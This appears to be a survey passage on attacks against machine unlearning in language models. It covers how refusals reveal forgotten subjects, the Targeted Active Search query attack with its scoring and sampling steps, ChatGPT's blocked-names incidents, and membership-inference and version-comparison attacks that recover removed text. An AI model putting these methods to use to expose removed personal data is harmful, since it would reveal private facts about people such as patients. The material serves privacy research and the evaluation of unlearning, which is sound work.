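A retrained model scores 0.4 on authors it knows nothing about because even a wrong guess can share most of its words with the correct answer. If the model wrongly guesses that "Evelyn Desmet was born in Antwerp", five of the six words still match. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, object to ROUGE-L as a measure of forgetting for this reason, since a reply can score well by echoing the question. The flaw doesn't matter here, because the score still distinguishes replies that have the form of an answer from "I don't know".

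A second test, which used models fine-tuned on BBC News articles, gave a milder result. The researchers measured how closely the generated text resembled the original articles. Averaged over four measures of similarity, the template replies differed from the retrained model by 11.3 points, compared with 1.6 for ECO and 71.2 for the original model. Five of the seven other methods in the comparison did worse than the templates. Neither a retrained model's text nor a refusal has much in common with the original article, so the two get similar scores, even though any reader could tell a made-up news story from an apology.

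Both tests compare wording and don't measure how often an attacker could identify the forgotten subject. The canned replies also came from outside the model and appeared every time the classifier fired, whereas a model trained to refuse may decline some forget-set questions and answer others.

Liu and colleagues do warn, however, that someone who gets a template reply about a particular person might infer that the developer had trained the classifier to recognise that person, and might then exploit the person's characteristics, behaviour or medical condition. They also report that models often invent answers about data they were not trained on, but cite only "preliminary experiments" and give no figures. Yuan and colleagues provide firmer evidence, as they checked TOFU's retain model and found mostly hallucinations.

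### Forgotten authors compared with strangers

Tiwary and colleagues came closer to testing the inference. They rewrote TOFU's forget-set questions to be about newly invented authors who were not in the training data. They asked both sets of questions of models trained with DPO to prefer "I don't know" on the forget set, and measured whether the text of a reply showed which set its question came from.

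One of their measures is very simple. A reply scores 0.6 if it opens with "I" or a contraction such as "I'm", and 1 if it contains at least two negations such as "not" or "don't". The AUC is the probability that a random reply about a forgotten author scores higher than a random reply about a stranger, with ties counting as half. For a retrained model it was about 0.5, as expected, because that model wasn't trained on the forgotten authors either. After DPO it was 0.61 for a Llama model with 1 billion weights, 0.73 for one with 3 billion and 0.88 for one with 8 billion.

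The original models also had an AUC of about 0.5, which supports the first step of the argument. They had learned about the forgotten authors and answered questions about them. If they had often declined questions about strangers, the strangers' replies would have scored higher and the AUC would have fallen below 0.5. So they probably made up answers about strangers. However, these models had just been fine-tuned on thousands of questions that all had answers, and an ordinary chatbot may be more likely to say it doesn't know.

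The smallest model may have revealed less about what was removed because the unlearning had also damaged its ability to answer retained questions, so its refusals about the removed people stood out less. Its replies to retained questions contained only 15% of the new information in the correct answers, compared with 85% for the middle model and 98% for the largest.

The figure of 0.88 comes from a measure that Tiwary and colleagues designed to detect "I don't know" replies. They also combined it with three others, which detect similarity to stock refusals, statements compatible with not knowing, and repetitive text. The combined score is the highest of a reply's four rankings, and the largest model's AUC on this score was only about 0.65. A reply about a stranger can rank high on any of the four measures, which probably lowers the AUC. An attacker who suspects refusal training would use the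 "I don't know" measure alone.

Tiwary and colleagues connect such traces with the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. They describe template refusals as high-confidence signals that an item was in the forget set. An AUC of 0.88 for single replies is well short of certainty, but an outsider can ask more than one question.

### How refusals add up

A hypothetical example shows the effect of repeated questions. Suppose an outsider has a list of 223 authors and knows that the developer has unlearned exactly one of them. The model declines 95% of questions about the forgotten author and 3% of questions about each of the others. These refusal rates are invented, but 223 is the number of candidates that Au and colleagues drew from TOFU for Targeted Active Search, their attack for finding forgotten subjects.

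Before asking anything, the outsider gives every author odds of 1 to 222. Each refusal about an author multiplies that author's odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a refusal if the author was forgotten divided by its probability if not:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ refusals}=\frac{1}{222}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.03}\right)^{n}$$

The ratio is about 31.7, so one refusal raises the odds to 0.14, which is a probability of 12%. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for a model that declines 60% of questions about the other authors.

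| Refusals in a row | Probability if the model declines 3% of other questions | Probability if it declines 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 82% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 99% | 1.8% |

Counting authors gives the same result. If the outsider asks one question about each author, the model will probably decline for the forgotten author and, by chance, for about seven others, so each refusal has roughly a one in eight chance of being about the forgotten author. After three questions about each, the chance that any other author has drawn three refusals is under 1%. At the higher rate, about 48 others will have drawn three refusals, and the outsider can't tell which author was forgotten.

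The model declines 95% of questions about the forgotten author in both columns. The columns differ in how it responds to questions about everyone else, so a refusal reveals who was removed only when it stands out from the model's ordinary refusals. For the same reason, Jane Roe would be safer with an assistant that declines to discuss any patient's medication than with one that declines only when asked about hers.

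A proper answer is also evidence, because it lowers the odds that an author was removed. With the 3% rate, an answer divides those odds by about 19, so two refusals followed by an answer bring the probability back down from 82% to 19%. With the 60% rate, an answer divides the odds by 8, while a refusal multiplies them by only about 1.6, so the outsider learns mostly by ruling people out. Few people would want to use a model that declines most of their questions, and refusing more often slows the outsider without stopping them, since 22 refusals in a row would still give a probability of 99%.

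All these calculations assume that refusals are independent, meaning that once we know whether an author was forgotten, one refusal doesn't change the probability of the next. Real refusals often come in clusters. Suppose the 3% comes from about seven obscure authors about whom the model declines every question, and it answers every question about the rest. Three refusals then leave the probability that an author was forgotten at about 11%, because the model would also refuse three times for any of those seven. Asking the same question three times in slightly different words has a similar problem. A careful outsider would vary the topic and ask each question about several other people to see whether the model declines it for everyone.

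The wording of a refusal can distinguish the forgotten author from others more clearly than the refusal rate does. Suppose the model declines 60% of questions about other authors, but uses one particular sentence in reply to only 2% of those questions and to 95% of questions about the forgotten author. If the outsider counts only that sentence, two such replies about an author raise the probability that this is the forgotten one to 91%. The "Unfortunately," in Peleg and colleagues' refusal could become such a marker if the model's other refusals lack it.

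The contrast can also shrink when the unlearning method imitates how the model normally responds to questions it can't answer. Au and colleagues found the signal weakest in a Gemma model unlearned with LUNAR. That model declined questions about the forgotten author the same way it declined questions about people it had never learned about.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT noticed that it could not write the name "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that it replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media found the same behavior with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a New York Times report syndicated in Deccan Herald, also lists David Faber, a television news anchor, and Brian Hood,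 an Australian mayor.

The cause appears to have been a filter rather than unlearning. OpenAI told the New York Times that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" for privacy protection, and the AI Incident Database's *David Mayer* entry attributes the errors to hard-coded filters. According to 404 Media, the error appeared even when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The name was not in that prompt but would have been in the reply, so something was probably checking the output as it was generated.

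ChatGPT writes other people's names without trouble, so one or two attempts were enough to show that somebody or something had singled out these names. Working out why was much harder, and several plausible guesses would have been wrong.

Zittrain said he hadn't asked OpenAI to exclude him, though users could reasonably have assumed he had, because he has lectured on the right to be forgotten. "David Mayer" might have looked like someone with something to hide, especially since a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used the name as an alias. It was also the name of a theatre professor in Manchester, who spent his last years dealing with the confusion and died in 2023. The filter blocked a string of letters, so users could not tell which David Mayer it was meant for, if any.

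Hood's case shows how badly a guess can go wrong. ChatGPT had told people that he was found guilty in a bribery scandal at a company owned by Australia's central bank. According to Fortune (2023), his lawyers said that he had reported the bribes and was never charged. He took legal action against OpenAI. Someone who noticed the block and concluded that Hood had a criminal past would have believed the same falsehood he was complaining about. ChatGPT had also cited sexual harassment accusations against Turley that seem not to exist. He called it "chilling" to be falsely named and then "effectively erased".

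It is less certain how the other names got onto the list. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* treats the explanations as speculation. Benj Edwards, a reporter at Ars Technica, replied in the comments that the filter dated from April 2023 and began with Hood's complaint. OpenAI would not discuss individual cases, and ChatGPT's answers did not explain the list either. After OpenAI had fixed the problem with Mayer, the New York Times got a reply from ChatGPT that it could normally mention any name unless something harmful or private was involved. However, The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other names still caused the error.

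### Other explanations for a refusal

A refusal that stands out is evidence of special treatment, but that treatment may not be unlearning. A company can meet a removal request without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's current help page, *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, describes a successful request as one that stops the information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, which an output filter could do.

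A refusal does not prove that the information was in the training data, since a provider may block a name as a precaution or by mistake. ChatGPT can also search the web, so OpenAI might need to suppress a detail that the model never learned.

The hidden information may be false. OpenAI accepts removal requests about material that is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate, and is more likely to grant them when the material is false or outdated. If Jane Roe had written to the hospital because a clerk entered another patient's HIV prescription in her notes, the assistant's refusal would look the same as if the prescription were hers.

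Models also decline to answer because safety training taught them to refuse requests for private or dangerous information, and sometimes because they don't know the answer. Unlearning can also cause refusals about people nobody meant to hide. When Au and colleagues had models forget the relation between two particular entities, some models also refused questions that paired one of them with somebody else. An outsider who treats every refusal as evidence of deliberate removal will therefore list some relations that nobody tried to remove.

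Asking more questions doesn't solve this problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a provider has unlearned one name and filtered four others for unrelated reasons, and that all five produce the same refusal at the same rate. A few questions will separate these five names from all others. After that, each further refusal is equally likely under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that any given one of the five was unlearned stays at one in five. The outsider needs some other difference between filtered and unlearned names. ChatGPT's filter could be distinguished because it cut off the conversation with an error message, whereas a model trained to refuse replies with a sentence and continues the conversation.

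## Identifying the forgotten subject from the model's replies alone

The 223-author example used made-up refusal rates, but Au and colleagues ran this kind of search on real models. Their attack, Targeted Active Search, identified the right target in every run where the developer had unlearned a single person or a single pair of companies. It also recovered most of the topics the model no longer discussed. However, the experiments cover only a few targets and give the attacker a helpful starting point.

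### What the attacker has to work with

The attacker can send the model questions and read its replies, but has no access to its output probabilities, its weights, a copy of the model from before the unlearning, or any part of the forget set. Other searches of this kind need more access. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found 31 of the 36 topics that an open model's safety training had taught it to refuse, but its method requires the attacker to write the beginning of the model's reply.

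The attacker does have a collection of retained questions, which are questions the developer did not unlearn. The attacker uses the names in them as the candidates and the rest of the wording as templates. For instance, removing the name from "Where was author Evelyn Desmet born?" leaves a template that fits any author.

Au and colleagues stress that their attacker gets no list of candidate subjects, whereas the attacker in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) tests given examples. But the retained questions amount to such a list, and it always includes the target, because the experiments split each target's questions between the forget set and the retain set.

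A hospital is unlikely to publish the questions it used to fine-tune an assistant. Jane Roe's neighbour, who already knows her name, doesn't need them and can ask the assistant about her medication. The search is more useful to somebody who wants to know which of a hospital's patients had information removed, but that person would first need a list of patients.

The attack's second goal is to work out which questions about the target were in the forget set. This is the more harmful part for Jane Roe, because learning that the hospital removed information about her HIV treatment reveals much more than learning that it removed something about her.

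### How the search spends its questions

A program first scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles a refusal, in wording or in meaning. A reply that scores at least 0.5 counts as a refusal. The program is meant to exclude ordinary negative answers. For example, "There is no information about her pseudonyms" may be a correct reply about an author who never used one, so that wording alone doesn't count as a refusal.

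Each candidate has two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which both start at 1. The program adds 4 to a candidate's $\alpha$ when the model refuses a question about that candidate, and adds 1 to $\beta$ when the model answers. The candidate's suspicion score is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

| Replies about one candidate | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
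| 1 refusal | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 refusals | 13 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 1 refusal, 4 answers | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 4 answers | 1 | 5 | 0.17 |

The two numbers also define a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that is wide after a few replies and narrow after many. To choose the next question, the program uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from each candidate's distribution and picks the candidate with the highest value. This is usually a suspicious candidate, but sometimes it is one with only one or two replies, so one early answer doesn't permanently rule out the real target.

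Templates also have scores, which move in the opposite direction, falling when the model refuses and rising when it answers. If the model won't name anybody's favourite colour, the program soon asks about favourite colours less often, because those refusals don't help identify the target. A template that the model refuses to answer only for the target also loses a little, but its score stays high because most of the early questions are about other people.

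On PISTOL, a set of questions about contracts between invented companies, the target is a pair of companies, so a refusal doesn't show which one caused it. The program divides the refusal's 4 points between them in proportion to their suspicion scores. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, the first company gets 3.2 points. An answer lowers suspicion of both companies by the full amount. The program also asks about each pair in both orders, since a model may refuse questions about A's contract with B but not about B's contract with A.

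The search has three phases. Up to a fifth of the questions go to a warm-up that covers many candidates and templates, and at least 70% go to Thompson sampling. After these two phases, the leading candidate may have had thirty questions and the runner-up two, so their scores are not comparable. The remaining tenth therefore goes to a final check, in which the program asks the leading candidates the same questions and ranks them by their average refusal score. Without this check, accuracy on PISTOL never rose above 0.75, however many questions the program asked.

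Finally, the program puts the winning name into every template, sends the resulting questions to the model and keeps the ones the model refuses to answer. These questions are the attacker's guesses at the forget set.

Au and colleagues justify giving refusals extra weight with a likelihood ratio. Suppose the model refuses a question about a forgotten candidate with probability $p_1$ and a question about any other candidate with probability $p_0$. A reply then changes the log-odds that the candidate is the target by

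$$\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}\ \text{ for a refusal,}\qquad \log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\ \text{ for an answer.}$$

An answer is strong evidence when $p_1$ is near 1 and $p_0$ is small, not weak evidence as they argue, because the second expression becomes strongly negative as $p_1$ approaches 1. With the 95% and 3% from the 223-author example, a refusal adds 3.5 and an answer subtracts 3.0. The weight of 4 makes sense if the model refuses only about half of the questions about the target, since a refusal then adds 2.8 and an answer subtracts 0.7. That refusal rate is probably closer to the one in these experiments, in which the model should still answer the target's retained questions.

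### Results for a single target

Au and colleagues tested the attack on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B. They applied three unlearning methods to each model: DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal; NPO, which only lowers the probability of the old answer; and LUNAR, which shifts activations towards those of questions the model can't answer. They ran each combination of model and method three times.

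They used three datasets. On TOFU, the attacker had 223 candidate names. On DUSK, where the forget and retain sets share some knowledge, the attacker had 71 candidates. Shen and colleagues describe PISTOL as covering 20 contracts between companies with randomly generated names, with 20 questions about each contract. The attacker had 24 candidate companies there, which make 552 ordered pairs.

Au and colleagues ran four simpler searches for comparison. The random search does not use earlier replies. The greedy search keeps returning to the candidate with the strongest single refusal so far. The upper confidence bound (UCB) search ranks candidates by their average refusal score plus a bonus for those that have had fewer questions. The last search asks every question. The table gives the share of runs in which each search identified the target.

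| Search | DUSK | PISTOL | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85% | 30% | 19% |
| Greedy | 41% | 30% | 33% |
| UCB | 93% | 85% | 88% |
| Every question | 100% | 89% | ran out of memory |
| Targeted Active Search | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On PISTOL, the greedy search queried the right pair in 85% of runs but ranked it first in only 30%, because it got stuck on stray refusals about neighbouring contracts. Even the exhaustive search, which used every question, didn't always separate the target from its neighbours. It had every reply that Targeted Active Search could have obtained, so its errors probably came from how it weighed them. The result also suggests that a developer can't hide a target just by letting the model refuse similar questions too.

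Targeted Active Search used 500 questions on DUSK, 1,000 on PISTOL and 5,000 on TOFU. Accuracy was already perfect after 100 questions on DUSK and nearly perfect after about 300 on PISTOL, while TOFU took about 3,000.

Au and colleagues' search on TOFU used 5,000 questions, about three-quarters of the 6,690 possible ones. Before searching, they had a language model rewrite 3,606 question templates as 74 general ones, and they kept the 30 that ask for a short fact. Combining those 30 with the 223 names gives the 6,690 questions. Au and colleagues compare the 5,000 with the 804,138 questions that the original templates would give, which makes the share only 0.6%, but many of those templates are paraphrases of one another. A version of the search that stops once one candidate is clearly ahead needed 2,488 questions, but it relies on knowing that there is only one target.

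The rewritten templates also explain the attack's lead over UCB on TOFU. When Au and colleagues ran Targeted Active Search on the original 3,606 templates, it identified the target in 88% of runs, the same as UCB. It used only 0.6% of the possible questions, so a small budget can be enough to identify the target in most runs, but other adaptive searches can do about as well with that budget.

### What it means to recover a forgotten question

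Prompt recall is the share of the forget set's questions that the attack recovers. It averaged 0.861 on DUSK, 0.954 on PISTOL and 0.873 on TOFU. Precision, the share of the attacker's guesses that match the forget set, was lower, at 0.680, 0.658 and 0.576 respectively.

Au and colleagues consider recall more important, because a wrong guess does the attacker little harm, while a missed question stays hidden. But a wrong guess can harm the person it is about. At these rates, between a third and two-fifths of the guesses are wrong, and an attacker might conclude that a hospital had removed a patient's psychiatric history when she never had one.

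The scoring is also generous. Llama3-8B judged whether each guess matched a forgotten question, and it accepted any two questions about the same person and the same general topic. The forgotten author on TOFU was Jaime Vasquez, and one forgotten question was "Are the details of Jaime Vasquez's birth documented?" Asking when or where Vasquez was born counted as recovering it. A guess about whether all of Vasquez's books have the same setting counted as recovering a question about the inspiration for the novels. Au and colleagues also wrote a stricter judge that requires the same fact, but they report no results from it. The attack therefore recovers topics more than exact questions, although the topic alone could be enough to expose a patient.

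The forget sets were also small. The reported averages and standard deviations are consistent with 8 forgotten questions on DUSK, 17 on PISTOL and 7 on TOFU. If so, missing one question on TOFU would lower a model's recall by 14 percentage points.

### Hiding the answer does not hide the target

Developers usually check unlearning by testing whether the model still gives the old answer. One such test is ROUGE-1, which measures how many of the correct answer's words appear in the model's reply. Au and colleagues compared it with how much of the forget set their attack recovered. These are averages over the three datasets:

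| Method | Answer overlap (ROUGE-1) | Prompt recall | Prompt precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.227 | 0.966 | 0.586 |
| NPO | 0.041 | 0.943 | 0.530 |
| LUNAR | 0.124 | 0.780 | 0.799 |

NPO hid the answers best, yet the attack recovered 94% of its forgotten questions. On PISTOL, the attack recovered 96.1% of the questions even though NPO's replies had no overlap with the forgotten answers. LUNAR's replies contained more of the answers but revealed less of the forget set.

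Answer overlap and recall are almost unrelated across the nine combinations of method and dataset, with a correlation of about 0.06. Nine averages are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but they show that a model can pass the usual test while its replies reveal most of what the developer removed. This is unsurprising with DPO, because the training step that suppresses the answer also makes the refusal more likely.

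After DPO, the model refuses nearly all the forgotten questions and many others about the same target, so the attacker finds nearly all the forgotten questions but also makes wrong guesses. After LUNAR, the model refuses a narrower set of questions, so the attacker recovers fewer of the forgotten ones, but about 80% of the guesses are right. LUNAR's recall on TOFU averaged 0.667 and varied widely, which is consistent with three models revealing seven, five and two of the seven questions.

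NPO is harder to explain, since nothing in its training objective favours a refusal. Au and colleagues group it with refusal methods but print none of its replies. Shen and colleagues had previously used NPO to unlearn the same pair of companies from Llama2-7B, and when they asked for the date of the contract, the model made one up. They also scored how closely replies resembled stock refusals. On PISTOL, NPO scored 0.352 and a retrained model scored 0.355, while DPO scored 0.524.

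On TOFU, by contrast, NPO scored 0.509, close to DPO's 0.515 and above the retrained model's 0.429, so it can produce replies that resemble refusals. Au and colleagues may have trained their PISTOL models differently, or their program may have counted other odd replies as refusals. The 96.1% is good evidence that NPO left a recognisable trace on PISTOL, but weaker evidence that the trace was a refusal.

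### Refusals that look like ordinary ignorance

Targeted Active Search performed worst on Gemma-7B. With the original TOFU templates, it found Vasquez in every run on the two Llama models but in only half of the runs on Gemma. Au and colleagues attribute the failures to LUNAR, whose refusals were hard to distinguish from Gemma's ordinary ones.

The original templates probably made this worse. Many of TOFU's questions are written for one author, so substituting another name can easily produce a question that the training data never answered. For example, one of the attacker's wrong guesses was about veterinary themes in Vasquez's books. If Gemma declines such questions about any author, its refusals about Vasquez don't stand out. Questions such as where an author was born are more likely to have an answer for every author.

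The limit of 5,000 questions probably mattered too. With 3,606 templates, that allows about 1.4 questions per template, too few to learn which templates draw refusals no matter whom they ask about. With 30 templates, it allows about 167 each. Once Au and colleagues switched to the rewritten templates, the attack identified Vasquez on Gemma every time. LUNAR's imitation of ordinary ignorance therefore gave some protection against clumsy questions, but not against well-chosen ones.

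The 50% figure comes from very few runs. Overall accuracy with the original templates was 0.875, which is higher than the 0.833 average of 0.5, 1 and 1. Both the overall accuracy and the reported spread are consistent with six Gemma runs, three of which failed, instead of nine.

### How far the results extend

The perfect record covers only three targets: a person called Roland Lancaster in every single-target run on DUSK, Vasquez in every run on TOFU, and the same two companies in every run on PISTOL. The attack worked across a variety of models and methods, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. The results are weaker evidence of how well it would identify other people, some of whom may be harder to tell apart from the rest.

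Au and colleagues also tried unlearning two people at once on DUSK and TOFU, which added six new names. In all 36 runs, both targets ranked above everyone else. But the attacker doesn't know how many people the developer unlearned, so has to decide where to cut off the list. The program cuts it at the largest drop in average refusal score, which gave the wrong number of people in 10 runs. It named only one person in six of those runs, and in the other four it named a third person who hadn't been unlearned. Nobody has tested the attack on a model with dozens of forgotten people, which a hospital might have after a few years of removal requests.

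The reported experiments also don't include a model that had not undergone unlearning. The program always cuts the list somewhere, so it would name at least one person even for such a model. The attacker should be able to recognize this case by a low refusal score, but the experiments don't show how low the score would be.

All three models are small, with 7 or 8 billion weights. A commercial chatbot might decline more questions about obscure people, which would make the target harder to pick out. Its provider could also notice thousands of similar questions from one account. Size alone may not hide the target, though. In tests by Tiwary and colleagues, refusals from models trained with DPO became easier to detect as the models grew from 1 billion to 8 billion weights.

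As of early December 2026, no one seems to have replicated Targeted Active Search or replied to it directly. The closest independent evidence comes from Tiwary and colleagues, whose attacker also sees only text but judges each reply separately. That attacker did much worse, against NPO as well as DPO. For NPO on the largest model, its combined score was no better than chance on two of TOFU's three forget sets and had an AUC of about 0.57 on the third.

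One reason for the difference is that Targeted Active Search adds up the evidence from many replies. Another may be that it only compares candidates from data that the model learned. The model should be able to answer at least the basic questions about each of them, so a failure to do so is suspicious. An evasive or confused reply about someone the model never learned about is unremarkable, so an attacker who had to guess which people it knew about would lose much of that advantage.

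## Membership inference with probabilities, gradients or an earlier copy of the model

Targeted Active Search works from text alone, so it can succeed only if the model's replies look odd. An attacker who also has the probabilities behind a reply, the model's weights or an earlier copy of the model can find traces that aren't noticeable in the replies. Researchers have developed these attacks mostly on models unlearned by gradient ascent and related methods, and seldom on models trained to refuse. Their results show how much each kind of access helps an attacker, but are only indirect evidence about refusal training.

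### Probabilities from the current model

Suppose a service reports the probability a model assigns to any text. An attacker who suspects that the developer unlearned Evelyn Desmet's birthplace can look up the probability of "Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels". A low probability is weak evidence of unlearning, because the model also assigns low probabilities to most facts it never learned, and probabilities vary from one sentence to the next. The attacker needs to know what the probability of this sentence would be if the developer had unlearned it, and what it would be if the sentence had never been in the training data.

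Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, estimate both values with reference models, as in the older attacks that used shadow models. The attacker trains some models with the sentence and then unlearns it, trains others without it, and records the probability $p$ that each one gives to the answer. The attack, called U-LiRA, rescales these probabilities with $\phi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, fits a normal distribution to each group, and compares the target model's value $o$ with both:

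$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_{\text{unlearned}},\sigma^2_{\text{unlearned}})}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_{\text{never}},\sigma^2_{\text{never}})}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the models that unlearned the sentence average $-6$ on this scale, a probability of about 0.25%. The models that never saw it average $-3$, or about 5%, and the standard deviation is 1 in both groups. If the target model's value is $-5$, then $\Lambda=e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. An attacker who started with even odds now puts the chance that the developer unlearned the sentence at 82%. The unlearning is detectable here because it pushed the answer's probability below what a model that never saw the sentence would give it.

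A high ratio favours the case in which the sentence was in the training data and the developer then unlearned it, so it is evidence of both kinds of membership. It doesn't rule out a third case, in which the sentence was in the training data and is still in the retain set. The attacker also needs a candidate answer to test. Jane Roe's neighbour would have to guess the name of her drug, but could search for refusals just by asking about it.

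Many earlier evaluations applied a single rule to every item. On image classifiers, the best such attack was less than 55% accurate against the two strongest unlearning methods. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. Hayes and colleagues then fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 of their own, which were random strings, invented private facts such as a person's salary, and false answers to harmless questions. They unlearned one of these groups at a time, either by gradient ascent or by training further on the retained examples alone.

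U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% for the private facts or the false answers. When the model unlearned the random strings through training on the retained examples, U-LiRA's accuracy on them fell for the first two passes through the data, then returned to its starting level by the tenth. It rose again because the model's loss on the strings had become large enough to identify them.

Stopping at the right moment was difficult. Hayes and colleagues tried to stop unlearning each string once its probability had fallen below the average for models not trained on it. The probabilities of many of these strings kept falling because unlearning the remaining strings also affected them. The attack was still more than 75% accurate at the end.

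Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, consider even this test too lenient because it uses randomly chosen items. A model can often predict a typical text well without training on it, so the texts to be unlearned look like unseen texts even before unlearning. Their version, U-LiRA+, adds texts with wrong labels to the training data, such as an enthusiastic film review marked as negative. A model is unlikely to reproduce such a label unless it trained on it.

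The tests used two small language models trained to classify texts. In one test of unlearning by gradient ascent, U-LiRA detected 1.63% of the unlearned texts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. U-LiRA+ detected 17.23% at the same error rate, and its detection rate exceeded 70% elsewhere in the tests. These are deliberately hard cases, but people do ask companies to remove false records, so facts that a model could not have guessed may be more common in forget sets than in training data generally.

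In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) object to one of U-LiRA's two comparison groups, the models that never trained on the sentence. These models have not unlearned anything, whereas the target model has, and unlearning other items can change a model's probabilities even for sentences it never trained on. Their attack, RULI, replaces this group with models that never trained on the sentence but did unlearn something else. They keep the comparison with retrained models for a separate measure of how closely unlearning matches retraining.

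The correction would matter for refusal training, which often makes a model refuse questions about people outside the forget set too. An attacker who compared such a model with a retrained one might take these extra refusals as evidence that the developer had removed those people as well. When gradient ascent was used to unlearn text from Wikipedia, RULI detected up to 54% of the unlearned sequences at a false-positive rate of 1%. Naderloui and colleagues chose sequences that the model had memorised strongly, so ordinary text should be harder to detect. They also assume that the attacker knows the training and unlearning methods and can train reference models, of which they trained 90 for their image experiments.

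None of these experiments used refusal training. Simple fine-tuning on "I don't know" barely changes the probability of the old answer, so a test of that probability might detect only that the model once trained on the fact. The probability of the refusal changes much more, so an attacker could in principle apply the same likelihood-ratio test to the refusal, without having to guess the answer.

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) comes closer to a direct test, because it includes DPO, which in unlearning usually makes a refusal the preferred reply. After DPO, membership inference on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AUC between 0.998 and 1.000 for three topics. However, the AUC was already between 0.915 and 0.987 before unlearning, so most of the signal can't have come from unlearning.

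After gradient ascent, the AUC for the three topics was 0.70, 0.25 and 0.10. Although 0.10 is the lowest figure, it indicates nearly the worst possible protection. The attack ranks most pairs of items in the wrong order, so an attacker who realised this could reverse the ranking and reach 0.90.

### An earlier copy of the model

An earlier copy removes the need for much of this estimation because it shows how the model responded before the removal. Chen and colleagues started this line of work by comparing old and new classifiers. Their attacker gets a list of probabilities from each version and feeds the two lists, or the difference between them, to a second classifier, which predicts whether the record was deleted. The attacker trains this second classifier on outputs from pairs of shadow models, one from before a deletion and one from after.

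This worked better on some types of model than others. The AUC was 0.983 for a logistic regression model but only 0.506 for a small neural network trained on different data.

Chen and colleagues also found that they could prevent the attack by publishing only the predicted label, without probabilities. That defence would probably help less after refusal training, because the text changes from an answer to "I don't know". A neighbour who had asked about Jane Roe's medication last year and kept the reply could ask again and compare the replies. The neighbour would also have to ask about other patients, because a routine update to the assistant could change everybody's replies.

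Du and colleagues brought the two-version attack to language models. The simplest form of their Textual Unlearning Leakage Attack needs just one number from each version, such as the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on a text $x$ with label $y$. It treats the text as unlearned if

$$\big|\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(x,y)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(x,y)\big|>\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold. They tried three such numbers: the model's confidence in the label, the usual cross-entropy loss, and a third score called hinge loss. The table shows how many texts the attacker could identify correctly for each wrong guess, on average, when 64 texts were under test.

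| Unlearning method | Confidence | Cross-entropy loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4.6 | 27.6 | 4.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 14.3 | 4.7 | 18.2 |
| NPO | 10.6 | 5.9 | 21.8 |

Du and colleagues conclude that retraining is more vulnerable to this attack than approximate methods. In this table, that is true only for the cross-entropy loss, and retraining is the least vulnerable on the other two scores. As with the classifiers, retraining doesn't fully protect against the attack, because a version that has memorized a text must differ somewhere from one that hasn't. A plausible substitute answer would also be a difference.

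A stronger form of the attack uses the models' full outputs and reference models trained on similar data. It identified over 18% of the texts with an error rate below 0.1%. Du and colleagues tested retraining, gradient ascent, NPO and two other approximate methods, but not refusal training.

An earlier copy can also help an attacker recover the removed text itself, which is content leakage. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, later published as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, do this by exaggerating the difference between the two versions. At each step, they score a possible next word as

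$$\log q=\log p_{\text{new}}+w\,(\log p_{\text{old}}-\log p_{\text{new}}),$$

where $w$ is greater than 1. Suppose the old model had only half-memorised Desmet's birthplace. After "Evelyn Desmet was born in", it gives "Paris" a probability of 40% and "Brussels" 30%. A retrained model gives them 50% and 5%. If $w$ is 2, $q$ is proportional to $p_{\text{old}}^2/p_{\text{new}}$, which is 0.32 for "Paris" and 1.8 for "Brussels". The old model alone would have said Paris, but the comparison picks Brussels because its probability fell so sharply after the removal.

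Very unlikely words can have extreme ratios by chance, so Wu and colleagues consider only words that are at least 1/100,000 as probable as the most likely word under the old model.

They gave the attacker the first half of each removed text and counted how often the attack reproduced the rest exactly. On TOFU, the old Llama2-7B model alone reproduced 9.3% of the texts, and comparing it with the retrained model raised this to 13.3%. On MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, the comparison raised the rate for Phi-1.5, a smaller model, from 10.1% to 22.4%. The retrained models alone reproduced at most 1.3% of the texts on these two benchmarks. The comparison helped most when the old model had memorised the texts moderately well, because a model that has memorised them thoroughly will recite them without it.

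Wu and colleagues also ran the attack on simulated patient records. Their scenario is realistic when a model's weights are published, since users often keep old versions, or when someone saved a service's output probabilities before the removal.

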